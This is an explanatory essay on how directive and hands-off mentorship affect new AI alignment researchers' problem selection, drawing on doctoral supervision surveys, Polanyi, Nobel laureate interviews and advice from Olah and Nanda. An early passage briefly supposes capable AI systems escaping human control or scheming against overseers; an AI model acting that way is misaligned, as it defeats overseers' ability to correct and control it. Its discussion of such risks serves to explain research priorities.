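# How mentorship style shapes the research taste of new alignment researchers

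## What research taste is and what a mentor decides

New researchers in AI alignment usually learn the work under a mentor, and mentors differ in how much they decide for the people they teach. A newcomer with a computer science degree and a few free months might have three mentors to choose from. The first has already planned a project and its experiments, and wants her to start right away. The second sends five questions and asks her to pick one. The third asks for a two-page proposal and promises comments. She might well get a decent paper out of any of them. It is less clear how her choice would affect what she works on afterwards, whether she can run her own agenda, whether her work is new, and whether she can tell which problems matter.

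### Why problems are hard to choose in alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and keep pursuing them as they become more capable. Much of the field grew out of the fear that a very capable system with the wrong aims could escape human control.

Researchers don't agree on what "alignment" means, though. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals that go by the name. Under "task reliability", an aligned system does what its developers and users want. Under "social judiciousness", it doesn't create or worsen bad trends in society, such as misinformation or discrimination. Under "takeover avoidance", it doesn't steer the world towards outcomes people would reject. These ideals can conflict. Suppose the newcomer wants to make language models state fewer falsehoods. Someone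 who cares about reliability or misinformation should welcome the project, but someone who worries about takeover may object because it makes models more competent, and a more competent model with bad aims could scheme against its overseers more effectively. The newcomer has to take a side or adopt her mentor's, because she can't look up which is right.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar divide in a survey of 111 AI experts. One camp pictured AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and the two differed on how much safety work matters. Yet 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the split isn't simply over whether to worry.

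A newcomer might consult a ranking of research areas, which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to make in *Expert Survey*. They asked 53 experts to rate the areas they knew from a list of 105 technical ones, scoring importance and tractability separately. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Eight areas scored high on importance and low on tractability, including attempts to understand how models reason internally. The distinction is useful for choosing a project, since a problem can be very important and still be a poor choice for someone with three months.

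The ranking itself is weak evidence of what matters. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and about a tenth responded. The top-ranked area's importance score is an average of only three people's answers. Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked higher than theory, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year window puts slow work at a disadvantage.

Another difficulty is that the systems of most concern may not exist yet. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made this case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought people could still check the models of late 2025 by reading what they had done, and that the misbehaviour researchers had found was mostly easy to spot. The danger he rated highest would come from training systems at length to pursue goals in the real world, which he thought developers had barely begun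 to do. A researcher who accepts this view has to bet on which of today's experiments will still be informative about later systems.

People may also avoid the hard bets. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that newcomers tend to gravitate toward easy things and away from hard ones. This is one person's view, and he offers no measurements. If he is right, the third mentor in the example ought to worry that newcomers who are free to choose will pick easy problems. The first mentor should worry too, since a mentor can also assign an easy problem.

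### Two senses of research taste

Researchers call the skill of making such choices "taste". Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses the word narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Neel Nanda, who works in the same area and mentors many newcomers, uses it more broadly to mean judgement throughout a project. In his sense, taste also covers deciding whether an odd result deserves a week of work, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, when to give up, and what the researcher can honestly claim at the end.

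The two senses are compatible if "research taste" means the judgement a researcher uses in all open-ended decisions, and "problem selection" means the part of that judgement used to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

Problem selection is worth keeping separate because researchers get feedback on it so slowly. A researcher can often spot a badly designed experiment within hours or days and design a better one the same week. Testing whether an idea was worth having takes months, and Olah points out that a researcher therefore gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. At three a year, she would have a dozen outcomes to learn from after four years, compared with perhaps hundreds of individual experiments. In alignment the wait can be even longer, because a result about future systems may not be properly tested until those systems exist. MATS, a fellowship that places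 new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months, ends before most of this feedback could arrive.

In one of Olah's exercises, a student writes down a list of research ideas, has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. This takes an afternoon instead of several months. Nanda also regards a mentor's feedback as perhaps the quickest way to learn. But a rating is a proxy for how the research would turn out, so a student who learns from it will pick up the mentor's errors as well as their insight.

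Olah warns that a researcher's taste probably owes a lot to her advisor and collaborators, and that students who bend their interests to suit an advisor end up with ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality". He also reports that the AI researcher Christian Szegedy attributed most of his own mistakes to listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but cautions about survivorship bias, because the people who ignored their mentors and failed aren't around to give advice. He guesses that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive. Olah calls the piece a rough note, and it is a practitioner's opinion, but it fairly describes the problem that the person best placed to speed up a newcomer's learning is also the person most likely to pass on a blind spot.

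### Supervision styles

Most research on how much a mentor should decide concerns doctoral supervisors. In directive supervision, which many writers call "hands-on", the mentor sets or closely steers the topic, the methods or the schedule. In hands-off supervision, the student makes most decisions and the mentor intervenes little.

Real supervisors differ along more than one dimension, and Gatfield's *An Investigation into PhD Supervisory Management Styles* (2005) uses two. "Structure" covers how the supervisor manages the project. "Support" covers the optional, non-directive help that the supervisor and the institution provide, from building the student's confidence to office space and funding. Splitting each dimension into high and low gives four styles, which York University's *Supervision Styles* describes roughly as follows.

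| Style | Structure | Support | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Low | Low | Gives little direction and has little personal contact |
| Pastoral | Low | High | Offers a lot of personal care, but sets few tasks |
| Contractual | High | High | Directs the work and also looks after the relationship |
| Directorial | High | Low | Meets the student often about tasks and avoids other matters |

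The University of Toronto's *Supervision Guidelines for Faculty* treats topic selection as part of structure, along with meeting schedules, milestones, the speed of feedback and help with writing. This grouping is rather coarse for studying who picks the problem. A single "structure" score would blur the difference between a mentor who assigns a topic and then disappears for two months and one who leaves the topic entirely open but meets the student every week. Structure also doesn't measure warmth, since a mentor who hands over a finished plan may be kinder than either of them.

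How much freedom a supervisor gives a student depends on the customs of the discipline as well as the supervisor's temperament. The Toronto guidelines describe a history student whose supervisor asks him to come back in six months with a proposal, and a chemistry student on a funded project who reports to the lab every two weeks and often talks to her supervisor in between. Both supervisors are doing what is normal in their disciplines, and neither needs to have any special views about freedom.

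Mainhard, van der Rijst and colleagues (2009), in *A model for the supervisor–doctoral student relationship*, built a questionnaire on supervisors' behaviour and analysed answers from 96 doctoral students in education research in the Netherlands. One set of items measured leadership ("My supervisor gives me clear guidance"), and another measured the student's freedom ("My supervisor follows my proposals"). The two scores had a correlation of 0.29, so students who reported more guidance tended, weakly, to report more freedom too, which counts against the idea that more of one means less of the other. Students who like their supervisor may rate everything higher, which would produce some of that correlation. Even so, the result fits the idea that directive supervision has two separable parts, controlling (making the student's decisions) and advising (giving detailed guidance on decisions the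 student makes).

Gatfield's four styles don't specify when a student needs each one. Gurr (2001), in *Negotiating the Rackety Bridge*, proposed that this depends on how far the student has developed. He took the aim of every PhD to be "competent autonomy", and he drew a grid to track progress towards it. Tegner describes the grid's axes in *Supervision*, an account of trying it out as a supervisor. One axis runs from competently dependent to competently autonomous for the student, and the other from hands-on to hands-off for the supervisor. The idea is that the supervisor gives direction to a student who still depends on it, and withdraws as the student becomes able to work without it. Progress isn't steady, and a student may need more help again when starting to write the thesis.

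The two models give conflicting advice about the first weeks of a project, when the student is deciding what to work on. Gurr's model implies that a beginner needs the most direction. In York's guide, which follows Gatfield's work, the student starts by exploring possible topics with little structure or support, and the supervisor gives firm direction only once the student is refining the question. Kyrö, Walsh and colleagues (2019) interviewed 24 students and supervisors at Lund University in Sweden for *What determines supervision style?*, but the interviews don't resolve the conflict. Interviewees said that students tend to need more guidance early on and less after their first paper, but also that some want to lead their projects from the very beginning.

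Supervisors and students may not agree on what their supervision style is. In *Towards a better Alignment of PhD Student Development and Supervision Style* (2011), Meike Burow asked ten supervisor-student pairs in a Copenhagen plant biology department to mark their relationship on Gurr's grid. Only one pair agreed on both the student's independence and the supervisor's style, and eight of the ten supervisors thought they were more hands-off than their students did. Ten pairs is a tiny sample, but the disagreement is reason enough to check whose description researchers used in any study of supervision style.

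Both models provide terms for describing what mentors do. Gatfield drew his grid from 60 items in the literature and checked it in interviews with 12 supervisors, but he presented his account of how styles change over time as hypothetical. Gurr tried his grid with four doctoral students over three years and found that it prompted them to discuss what they needed. Neither researcher followed students of different supervisors to see how their work turned out, so evidence on the effects of mentorship has to come from elsewhere. Boehe wrote in *Supervisory styles* in 2014 that the literature still had no theory-based framework for matching styles to circumstances.

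### Outcomes, importance and selection

Researchers who study the effects of mentorship mostly track three outcomes. The simplest is topic choice, which covers what the student works on and how close it is to the mentor's own subjects. Independence is the ability to set and pursue one's own research agenda. It differs from autonomy, which is the freedom a student has during training, and researchers disagree about whether autonomy produces independence. Originality is how far work departs from what was already known. Researchers measure independence and originality in different ways, so a finding about either means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

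None of the three measures is the same as good judgment about what matters. A newcomer would score well on all three if she dropped her mentor's topic, set up her own group and applied an untried method to a question whose answer would change nothing. She would look like a follower if she stayed on her mentor's problem for ten years, even if she had thought hard about the alternatives and believed it was the most important one. Universities recognise this gap in principle, since, as Lee (2007) notes, they expect a successful doctoral student to make a contribution that is both original and valuable. Value is much harder to score than originality, and in alignment, scoring it would require judges who already know which problems matter.

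The other difficulty is that students and mentors choose each other. The US National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) states that most mentees have some say in choosing their research advisor, and that mentees and advisors often come together over shared interests. This can produce selection effects, which are differences in outcomes that arise because different students choose, or are chosen by, different mentors.

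Differences in who applies to each mentor can have a large effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 60% of newcomers who arrive with their own research question later run an independent agenda, that 20% of the rest do, and that mentoring makes no difference. A mentor who asks for proposals attracts 100 people, 80 of whom have a question. A mentor who assigns projects also attracts 100, of whom 20 have one. Years later, 52 of the first group are independent (48 plus 4), compared with 28 of the second (12 plus 16). Comparing the two groups could suggest that freedom nearly doubles independence, even though it has no effect in this example.

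The style labels can hide the same problem. York's descriptions pair the contractual style with a highly motivated student and the laissez-faire style with a student of limited motivation, so if contractual pairs did better, motivation could explain it. Even matching students perfectly at the start would not rule out reverse causation. Mainhard and colleagues stress that a supervisor's style towards a student depends partly on how that student behaves, so a mentor may, for example, step back because the student no longer needs her.

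## How judgement passes from mentor to student

A mentor has passed on research taste only if the student makes different decisions when the mentor isn't there. A mentor can also help a student's career without passing on any judgement, for instance by writing a good reference. Explanations of how taste passes from mentor to student rest mostly on theory and on scientists' and mentors' accounts of their own experience, so they are more useful for deciding what to look for than for proving that the process works.

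### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. Most cyclists couldn't tell a beginner how they keep their balance, and a beginner who memorised the physics would still fall off. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that much of scientific skill is like this. A manual can teach someone to take a measurement, but the rules for finding a good problem are vague and take judgement to apply. In a line quoted by Times Higher Education, he called a scientist's methods the maxims of an art, which the scientist applies "in his own original way to the problems of his own choice".

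*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) gives an example of such judgement. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. If he was right, this was far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. When Polanyi asked physicists about it, they shrugged. They couldn't find a fault in the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing. A newcomer with only the paper might have spent a year pursuing the result.

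If experts can't state the rules they use, they can't put them in a textbook, and a student has to learn them by working with an expert. Yu, in *Tradition, Authority and Originality in a Post-critical Perspective*, quotes Polanyi's description of what an apprentice sees, including how the master chooses problems, reacts to unforeseen difficulties, discusses other scientists' work, and speculates about "a hundred possibilities which are never to materialize". Those abandoned possibilities are especially useful for learning problem selection. A published paper describes the idea the researcher pursued and rarely mentions the ones she dropped, but a student who works with her hears about those too, and may hear why she dropped them.

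Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge was easy to lose. His example was the violin maker Stradivari, whose instruments people were still trying to reproduce, with microscopes and chemistry, more than 200 years later. He argued similarly that research centres outside Europe could hardly have made progress unless young scientists had first trained in Europe or Europeans had moved abroad. This is plausible, though new research centres lacked other things too.

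Learning by example has a drawback, which Polanyi accepted. He wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that it means submitting to authority. In the passage, quoted by Front Porch Republic, he adds that an apprentice absorbs even the rules that the master follows unknowingly, and has to imitate the master somewhat uncritically to do so. But a student who doesn't know what she is copying can't leave out the bad parts. If her mentor is too quick to dismiss theoretical work, she may become dismissive of it too, without ever having heard an argument against it.

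Yu explains that Polanyi expected a teacher's authority to fade as the student matured. Polanyi also distinguished general authority, which sets shared standards, from specific authority, which dictates conclusions. He thought science would stop at once if the President of the Royal Society had the final say on every scientific question. Yu classes a master's authority over an apprentice as general, but a mentor who dictates every project comes closer to the specific kind. Polanyi's theory therefore supports working alongside a mentor more than it supports always doing what the mentor says.

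### What Nobel laureates remembered

The best-known testimony about learning taste from a master comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. She interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States, and her *Scientific Elite* (1977) traces the careers of American laureates who won their prizes between 1907 and 1972. Her colleague Robert Merton had already drawn on the interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), so heavily that he later said she should have been a co-author.

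Almost all the laureates stressed the importance of finding problems as well as solving them. They said that taste in picking fundamental problems mattered most in their work, and they typically reported acquiring it during their training. One remembered a chemist who led him to look for important things instead of working on endless detail or small gains in accuracy. Another said he had learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment was as difficult as an important one, and often more so. Specific knowledge seems to have mattered much less. According to Yu, the laureates widely agreed that it wasn't the most valuable thing their masters taught them, and some had known the literature on a problem better than the master did.

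Merton thought that these students gained confidence as well as taste, because watching eminent scientists take on hard problems and succeed, often after a long delay, taught them that they could aim high and still cope. If so, a mentor's past partly makes up for slow feedback, since the student can see how bets from ten years ago turned out without the wait. Some lessons were blunter, and the biologist Seymour Benzer said that Max Delbrück had saved him from going "down the biochemical drain" by writing to Benzer's wife and asking her to tell him to stop writing so many papers.

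Merton also counted how many laureates had trained with other laureates. Of 55 American laureates, 34 (62%) had worked as young men under at least one Nobel prizewinner, but the students and masters had chosen each other. Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* that most of Zuckerman's laureates were quite selective about their mentors, and later about their own students. The collaboration also generally began before either person had won the prize, so a young scientist who could recognise a future laureate may already have had good taste.

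Working for an eminent scientist also has advantages unrelated to judgement. A commenter on *Teaching the Unteachable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists strong references, valuable contacts, the best equipment, freedom from teaching, and priority for applications. The commenter also suggests separating the figures from before and after the Second World War, because great laboratories were once so rare that a physics student at an elite university in 1930 might have found it hard to avoid a laureate.

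Zuckerman's laureates had all succeeded, but others could have trained in the same laboratories, picked up the same taste and never won a prize. The interviews are good evidence of what successful scientists believe they learned, but they can't show that learning it made them successful. Later researchers have looked for signs of tacit transfer in large collections of publications, which at least let them compare many students and mentors.

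### Predicting the mentor's answer

Polanyi's apprentice absorbs judgement without noticing, but Neel Nanda thinks a student can speed this up on purpose. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with examples. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, or "label", while in reinforcement learning the network has to act first and gets a score afterwards. A researcher who learns only from her own projects is doing a very slow kind of reinforcement learning, with a handful of scores a year, whereas a mentor can label ten ideas for her in an hour.

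In Nanda's method, the student writes down her questions before meeting her mentor, such as whether to run experiment A or B, or whether an odd result is interesting. Next to each one, she writes the answer she expects and why. Then she asks the mentor. If she predicted A and the mentor says B, she tries to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that she didn't. She puts the mentor's reasoning into her own words, asks what she has missed, and tries again if the mentor corrects her. Nanda counts this paraphrasing among his most effective ways of learning from people. The written prediction also helps, because without it the student could easily nod along to B and believe she would have said the same.

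He recommends a similar exercise with papers, in which the student reads the introduction and predicts the methods and results before reading on. Papers are plentiful, but they give worse feedback than a good mentor because studies that worked are more likely to be published, and a newcomer may assume that the researchers did everything for a good reason when some of it was careless.

Nanda divides taste into gut feeling, a conceptual framework (knowing how the methods work and when they fail), a picture of the field's important questions, and conviction. Labels mainly train gut feeling, whereas a student can learn much of the framework and the picture of the field by reading and talking to people. He attributes conviction more to personality, and warns that people tend to become confident long before their intuitions are any good.

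Nanda's method is compatible with Polanyi's theory. If a mentor can't fully explain why one experiment is better than another, the reasons they give may be partly guesswork, and the student won't gain much by paraphrasing them perfectly. But she can still learn by comparing her answers with the mentor's. After a few hundred comparisons, she may predict the mentor's answers well without being able to say how, which would mean she has acquired tacit knowledge.

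A student who correctly predicts her mentor's judgements nine times out of ten has only shown that she agrees with her mentor. Nanda acknowledges that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have bad taste. His evidence that mentoring helps is also personal. When he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made, but he doesn't compare students who used his method with students who didn't.

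### Exercises for choosing problems

Having a mentor rate a list of ideas is one of five exercises that Chris Olah suggests in *Research Taste Exercises*. Another is for the student to wait until somebody else publishes an idea she had but never tried, then compare the result with what she expected. She will probably have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so this will happen sooner or later. She then learns how the idea turned out rather than what a mentor thought of it.

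Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they pick problems and what their big picture is. Doctoral students often get a short meeting with a visiting researcher and spend it pitching their own project, and he suspects they would get more out of asking the visitor these questions. He also suggests reading the history of science and asking why some people worked on important directions that their contemporaries ignored.

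His last exercise deals with errors that a student shares with her community. She asks where her own taste, or her community's, has been wrong over the last few years. Then she picks a neighbouring school of research with different taste and tries to make the strongest case for its view. Someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks might have to argue for testing only how models behave. A mentor from her own school can't easily do this for her.

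Olah added suggestions from other researchers. Before committing more than a month to a project, Preetum Nakkiran writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what he expects to find, and asks for feedback. Rachel Prudden suggests imagining that another group has already published the paper and asking whether you would be excited to read it.

Olah thinks exercises like these helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but he tells readers to treat them with some skepticism. He also warns against looking for the perfect problem before getting any hands-on experience, and suggests helping with someone else's project for a while instead. This is a reason for a newcomer to start on a problem her mentor chose.

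### Learning by choosing

An assigned project mainly tests the mentor's judgement. When it ends, the student learns whether the mentor chose well, but she made no choice of her own to compare with the result, and she may never have heard the alternatives. Olah adds in *Research Taste Exercises* that bending your interests to suit an advisor "starves you of an opportunity to build taste".

Another argument for freedom is that people learn more from decisions they own. Nanda often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas and don't engage well with criticism, and he finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps them a lot. He thinks the best way to make your confidence match your accuracy is to pursue an exciting idea and watch it fail in ways you didn't expect. Motivation may matter as well. Polanyi advised scientists to choose problems that were neither too hard nor too easy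 for them, because those problems would involve them most and make them think hardest. A mentor who has known a student for a week may misjudge which problems those are.

Early in his career, one of the laureates in Merton's paper received a problem he couldn't fail to solve, because the method was well established. He instead worked on something about which nothing was known, and made one of his main contributions there. But studies of Nobel laureates leave out people who turned down the safe problem and got nowhere. In his reply to Olah, Sergey Gorbunov goes further and tells graduate students not to listen to their advisors at all, since graduate school is the only time when they can fail as often as they need to. He notes that students could use his advice as a reason to reject it.

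But a student may be able to test her judgement on a project without choosing it. At the start of an assigned project, she could write down how she expects it to go and which of the rejected options she would have preferred. She would miss the practice of coming up with options, and perhaps some of the motivation. If those losses are small, a directive mentor who explains the alternatives could teach problem selection nearly as well as one who leaves the student free, but making predictions would not make up for large losses. Neither Nanda nor Olah has data that would show how large they are.

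A mentor can also combine the two approaches over time through scaffolding, which is help that lets a learner do something she couldn't yet do alone and that the teacher gradually takes away. Gurr's advice that supervisors should withdraw as a student becomes more competent is a version of it. According to the theory of cognitive apprenticeship, experts tend to overlook how much of their thinking is automatic, so they should start by making it visible to the student, who watches and then tries it with help.

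The three mentors the newcomer was choosing between could be one mentor at different stages of teaching a student to select problems. On the first project, the mentor provides the plan but explains which alternatives they rejected. On the next, the student picks one of five questions and defends her choice. After that, she writes the proposal herself and the mentor only comments.

Nanda's advice to beginners is similar. He suggests they start with projects of one to five days, borrow the ideas (by extending a paper, for example), and not worry about whether the ideas are good. Later they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop the project after each sprint unless it is going well. In twelve weeks, a student could finish six two-week sprints and decide after each one what to do next. Two weeks is often enough to find out that a problem is intractable, but rarely enough to judge whether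 it matters.

Scaffolding only works if the mentor steps back. The disagreements within Burow's Copenhagen pairs suggest that mentors may be poor judges of whether they have done so.

### A small model of a mentor's bias

The "labels" account raises the question of how much a student should trust one person's quick ratings over her own slow results. A simple model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

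Suppose the student wants to know how valuable a certain kind of project is on a scale from 1 to 10. Each time her mentor rates an idea of that kind, the rating equals the true value plus a bias plus some noise. The bias is the same every time, and might come from the mentor's fondness for their own methods. The noise differs from one rating to the next and is zero on average. If the student takes the average of all the ratings as her estimate, her error is the bias plus the average of the noise. Squaring this and taking the expected value gives:

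expected squared error = bias² + (noise variance ÷ number of ratings)

More ratings reduce the noise but do nothing about the bias.

In this model, the mentor's ratings are one point too high on average and have a noise variance of 4, so a single rating typically falls about two points from that average. The student's own projects have no bias, but luck affects them more, so their noise variance is 9. The table also includes four mentors whose biases are typically about one point, and are equally likely to be upward or downward.

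| What the student learns from | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ratings from one mentor | 1 + 4/40 | 1.1 |
| Two projects of her own | 9/2 | 4.5 |
| Nine projects of her own | 9/9 | 1.0 |
| Ten ratings from each of four mentors with independent biases | 1/4 + 4/40 | 0.35 |
| Ten ratings from each of four mentors who all have the same bias | 1 + 4/40 | 1.1 |

The student could collect 40 ratings in a few afternoons, and they would be far more useful to her than two projects. At three projects a year, she would need three years to do better on her own. But even a thousand ratings from this mentor would not bring her error below 1, while her own results would keep improving her estimate. The mentor's ratings are therefore most valuable at the beginning, which fits the case for scaffolding. After two projects, she could also combine both sources, giving her mentor's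 ratings 80% of the weight and her own results 20%, which would reduce the error to about 0.88.

For the same number of ratings, averaging across four mentors is much more accurate than relying on one, because some will be too generous and others too harsh. This depends on their biases being independent. If all four trained in the same group or absorbed the same opinions from colleagues, they may share a bias that averaging does not remove. A student therefore gets a more useful second opinion from someone who is likely to make different mistakes.

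The model leaves out mentors' explanations of their ratings, which give the student a chance to spot the bias and correct for it in a way that a bare number doesn't. It also assumes a single fixed bias, although mentors are likely to be more reliable about familiar work than about unfamiliar work. Finally, it covers how the student learns to judge ideas, but not how she learns to come up with them.

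A new researcher's own results may also mislead her about which ideas are good. She can fail at a good but difficult project because she is inexperienced, and wrongly conclude that the idea was bad. If she does this repeatedly, she will learn to prefer easy problems.

Even when a student does the work well, she often has to rely on other people to tell her whether it was valuable. Reviewers and hiring committees can share a bias, just as mentors can. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, and thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. Yu recounts that scientific authorities suppressed one of Polanyi's own theories for about half a century before they turned out to be wrong.

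If the student's own results carry a community bias of one point, nine projects leave her with an error of 2.0 instead of 1.0, and she would need 90 projects to match her mentor's 40 ratings. If the mentor shares this bias, her results will seem to confirm the mentor's judgement when both are wrong.

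## What doctoral students say about directive and hands-off supervision

Scaffolding requires a mentor to give a beginner a lot of help without making her decisions for her. Several researchers have used questionnaires and interviews to ask doctoral students whether their mentors do this. The students' answers are good evidence of what supervision is like for them, but weaker evidence of whether they learn to choose good problems, because none of these researchers tested that.

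### The Aarhus survey

Models such as Gurr's assume that hands-on supervision goes with a dependent student. Wichmann-Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested this assumption in *Can hands-on supervision get out of hand?*, using answers from 1,243 doctoral students at Aarhus University in Denmark.

Aarhus University surveys its doctoral students every four years. The data probably come from the 2021 round, since the 2017 questionnaire had no questions about independence. The university sent the 2021 survey to 2,130 students, who marked how far they agreed with statements about their supervisor and their own work (Wichmann-Hansen, 2021, *Quality in the PhD Process 2021*).

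Wichmann-Hansen and Nielsen began with a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer in similar ways. The questions about directive supervision fell into two groups, controlling and advising, so a student who reported one did not necessarily report the other. *How to balance guidance and independence in supervision* (Wichmann-Hansen, 2024) gives examples of both. A controlling supervisor makes many important choices in the project and clearly expects the student to follow advice. An advising supervisor gives many specific tips and helps the student break her work into manageable subtasks.

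In a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors, students who reported more advising scored higher on independence, and those who reported more controlling scored lower. Satisfaction rose with both advising and controlling. "Independence" here meant the student's own sense of freedom and competence, so the measure partly captures autonomy.

Wichmann-Hansen's 2021 figures for the five faculties fit the same split. The table gives the percentage of students who agreed or somewhat agreed with each statement.

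| Statement | All | Arts | Business and social sciences | Health | Natural sciences | Technical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor makes many important choices | 38 | 17 | 20 | 48 | 47 | 43 |
| Supervisor expects me to follow advice | 63 | 44 | 51 | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Supervisor gives many specific tips | 75 | 73 | 77 | 78 | 76 | 69 |
| Supervisor helps break down my tasks | 50 | 48 | 54 | 52 | 48 | 46 |
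| I feel in control of the project | 77 | 74 | 81 | 81 | 74 | 71 |
| I can explore new research paths | 81 | 88 | 84 | 78 | 82 | 79 |

Students in health were nearly three times as likely as students in the arts to say that their supervisor made many of the important choices, but they were also more likely to feel in control of their projects. The two groups were about equally likely to get many specific tips. Faculties differ in much besides supervision, so this comparison can't show how a supervisor's control affects students. It does suggest that a supervisor can make quite a few decisions about a project without the student feeling that she has lost control of it. Across the university, 63% said their supervisor expected them to follow advice and 89% said their supervisor supported them in taking ownership of the project, so at least about half must have agreed with both.

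Students in different fields also differed in how much they wanted to decide. In the arts, 74% said it was important to make all the critical choices themselves, compared with 42% in the natural sciences. People who want to make their own choices may prefer the arts, or laboratory students may learn to expect less control.

External funding may explain some of the control supervisors have over students' projects. In 2021, 37% of the students said their project was part of a larger one that a supervisor managed, and in the technical sciences 55% did. *Does external funding push doctoral supervisors to be more directive?* (Wichmann-Hansen and Herrmann, 2017) used answers from 1,690 Danish doctoral students to test whether supervisors were more directive when they had secured outside funding for the student's project. It found this pattern in the health sciences but not in the natural sciences,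 and the results for the humanities and social sciences were ambiguous. A supervisor may therefore fix the topic because a grant requires it, whatever they believe about teaching.

### Is hands-off supervision the bigger danger?

Wichmann-Hansen and Nielsen conclude that supervisors should worry less about being too hands-on and more about being too hands-off, because the benefit of advising could outweigh the harm of controlling. Whether this conclusion follows depends on which supervisors one compares.

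Wichmann-Hansen combines high or low advising with high or low control to get four supervision styles. In the table below, high advising goes with a gain of *a* in independence and a gain of *s* in satisfaction. High control goes with a loss of *c* in independence and a gain of *t* in satisfaction. All four numbers are positive, hands-off supervision is the starting point, and the effects are additive.

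| Style | Advising | Controlling | How the supervisor handles planning | Independence | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Low | Low | Leaves it to the student | 0 | 0 |
| Scaffolding | High | Low | Suggests planning the month together and asks about her next steps | +*a* | +*s* |
| Authoritative | High | High | Tells her to make weekly plans and explains why | *a* − *c* | *s* + *t* |
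| Intervening | Low | High | Asks for a draft of the methods section by next week | −*c* | +*t* |

Scaffolding ranks highest for independence and intervening lowest, whatever the sizes of *a* and *c*. The sizes matter only for comparing authoritative with hands-off supervision. If *a* were 0.3 and *c* 0.2, students of authoritative supervisors would score 0.1 higher than students of hands-off ones. If the two numbers were swapped, they would score 0.1 lower.

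The conclusion is therefore good advice for a supervisor who can't give detailed guidance without also taking over the decisions, provided *a* is larger than *c*. A supervisor who can give that guidance and still leave the decisions to the student has no reason to accept the loss. The conclusion would be bad advice for a hands-off supervisor who responded by setting more deadlines without offering more help, since that would move the student from the first row to the last. "Give more advice" is a safer lesson to draw from the regressions than "be more hands-on".

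Part of the apparent harm from control may also come from how the questions were worded. A student who agrees that her supervisor makes many of the important choices is likely to disagree that she is in control of the project, because the two answers describe nearly the same situation. The result for advising is more informative, since getting a lot of tips doesn't in itself mean that a student has more freedom.

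Student satisfaction is a poor guide to which supervision style to use. Students with authoritative supervisors report the highest satisfaction, so a supervisor who went by student ratings would be encouraged to make more of the decisions, even if the students came to feel less independent. Ratings are also so high that they do little to distinguish one supervisor from another. In the 2025 round of Aarhus University's *PhD student survey*, 95% of respondents were satisfied with their supervisors.

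Wichmann-Hansen suggests that supervisors can advise without controlling by asking questions before giving an answer. In one example, a student wants to know whether her literature search is good enough. The supervisor first asks which databases she used and what she found, and then why she chose those keywords. The supervisor next asks a question that might change her approach, such as whether she would search differently if the aim were to find the relevant articles rather than every article, and suggests a next step only after that. A mentor could discuss a choice of research problem in the same way, giving the student plenty of guidance while still having her defend her own reasons.

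### Students who need different amounts of help

An average over more than a thousand students can hide that one style suits some of them and not others. Kam (1997), in *Style and quality in research supervision*, looked for such differences by mailing a questionnaire to 932 postgraduate research students, of whom 250 replied. Kam examined how much they relied on their supervisors for tasks including organising their work, solving problems and preparing their research. How a supervisor's style related to the quality of supervision depended on how much the student relied on the supervisor, and Kam concluded that there is no set prescription for good supervision.

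The Aarhus averages could hide opposite effects on different students. Suppose, for example, that close direction raises the quality of supervision by one point for the 60% of students who rely heavily on their supervisor and lowers it by one point for the other 40%. The average effect would be a gain of 0.2 points. A researcher who looked only at that average would recommend more direction for all students, including the 40% whose supervision it would make worse.

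Kam's result supports Gurr's advice to match the style to the student, but how much a student relies on a supervisor can change. A student may depend on her supervisor to solve problems because the supervisor has always solved them. If the supervisor keeps directing her because she seems to need it, she may stay dependent. Only 27% of the students replied, so Kam's sample may have missed many of those who had the least contact with their supervisors.

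Deane and Peterson (2011), in *Promoting Doctoral Students' Research Self-Efficacy*, argued for combining academic guidance with support for autonomy, which is close to what Wichmann-Hansen calls scaffolding. The outcome that interested them was self-efficacy, meaning a student's confidence that she can carry out research tasks. Confidence matters because a student without it may never try a problem of her own, but it can grow faster than her judgement, as Nanda warned.

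Freedom from control doesn't seem to be enough to make students confident, either. In the Aarhus figures, 77% of arts students often felt insecure about whether their work was good enough, compared with 56% in health, where supervisors made far more of the choices. Perhaps it is harder to judge the quality of work in the arts. If so, an arts student might need more advice even though she wants to make every decision herself.

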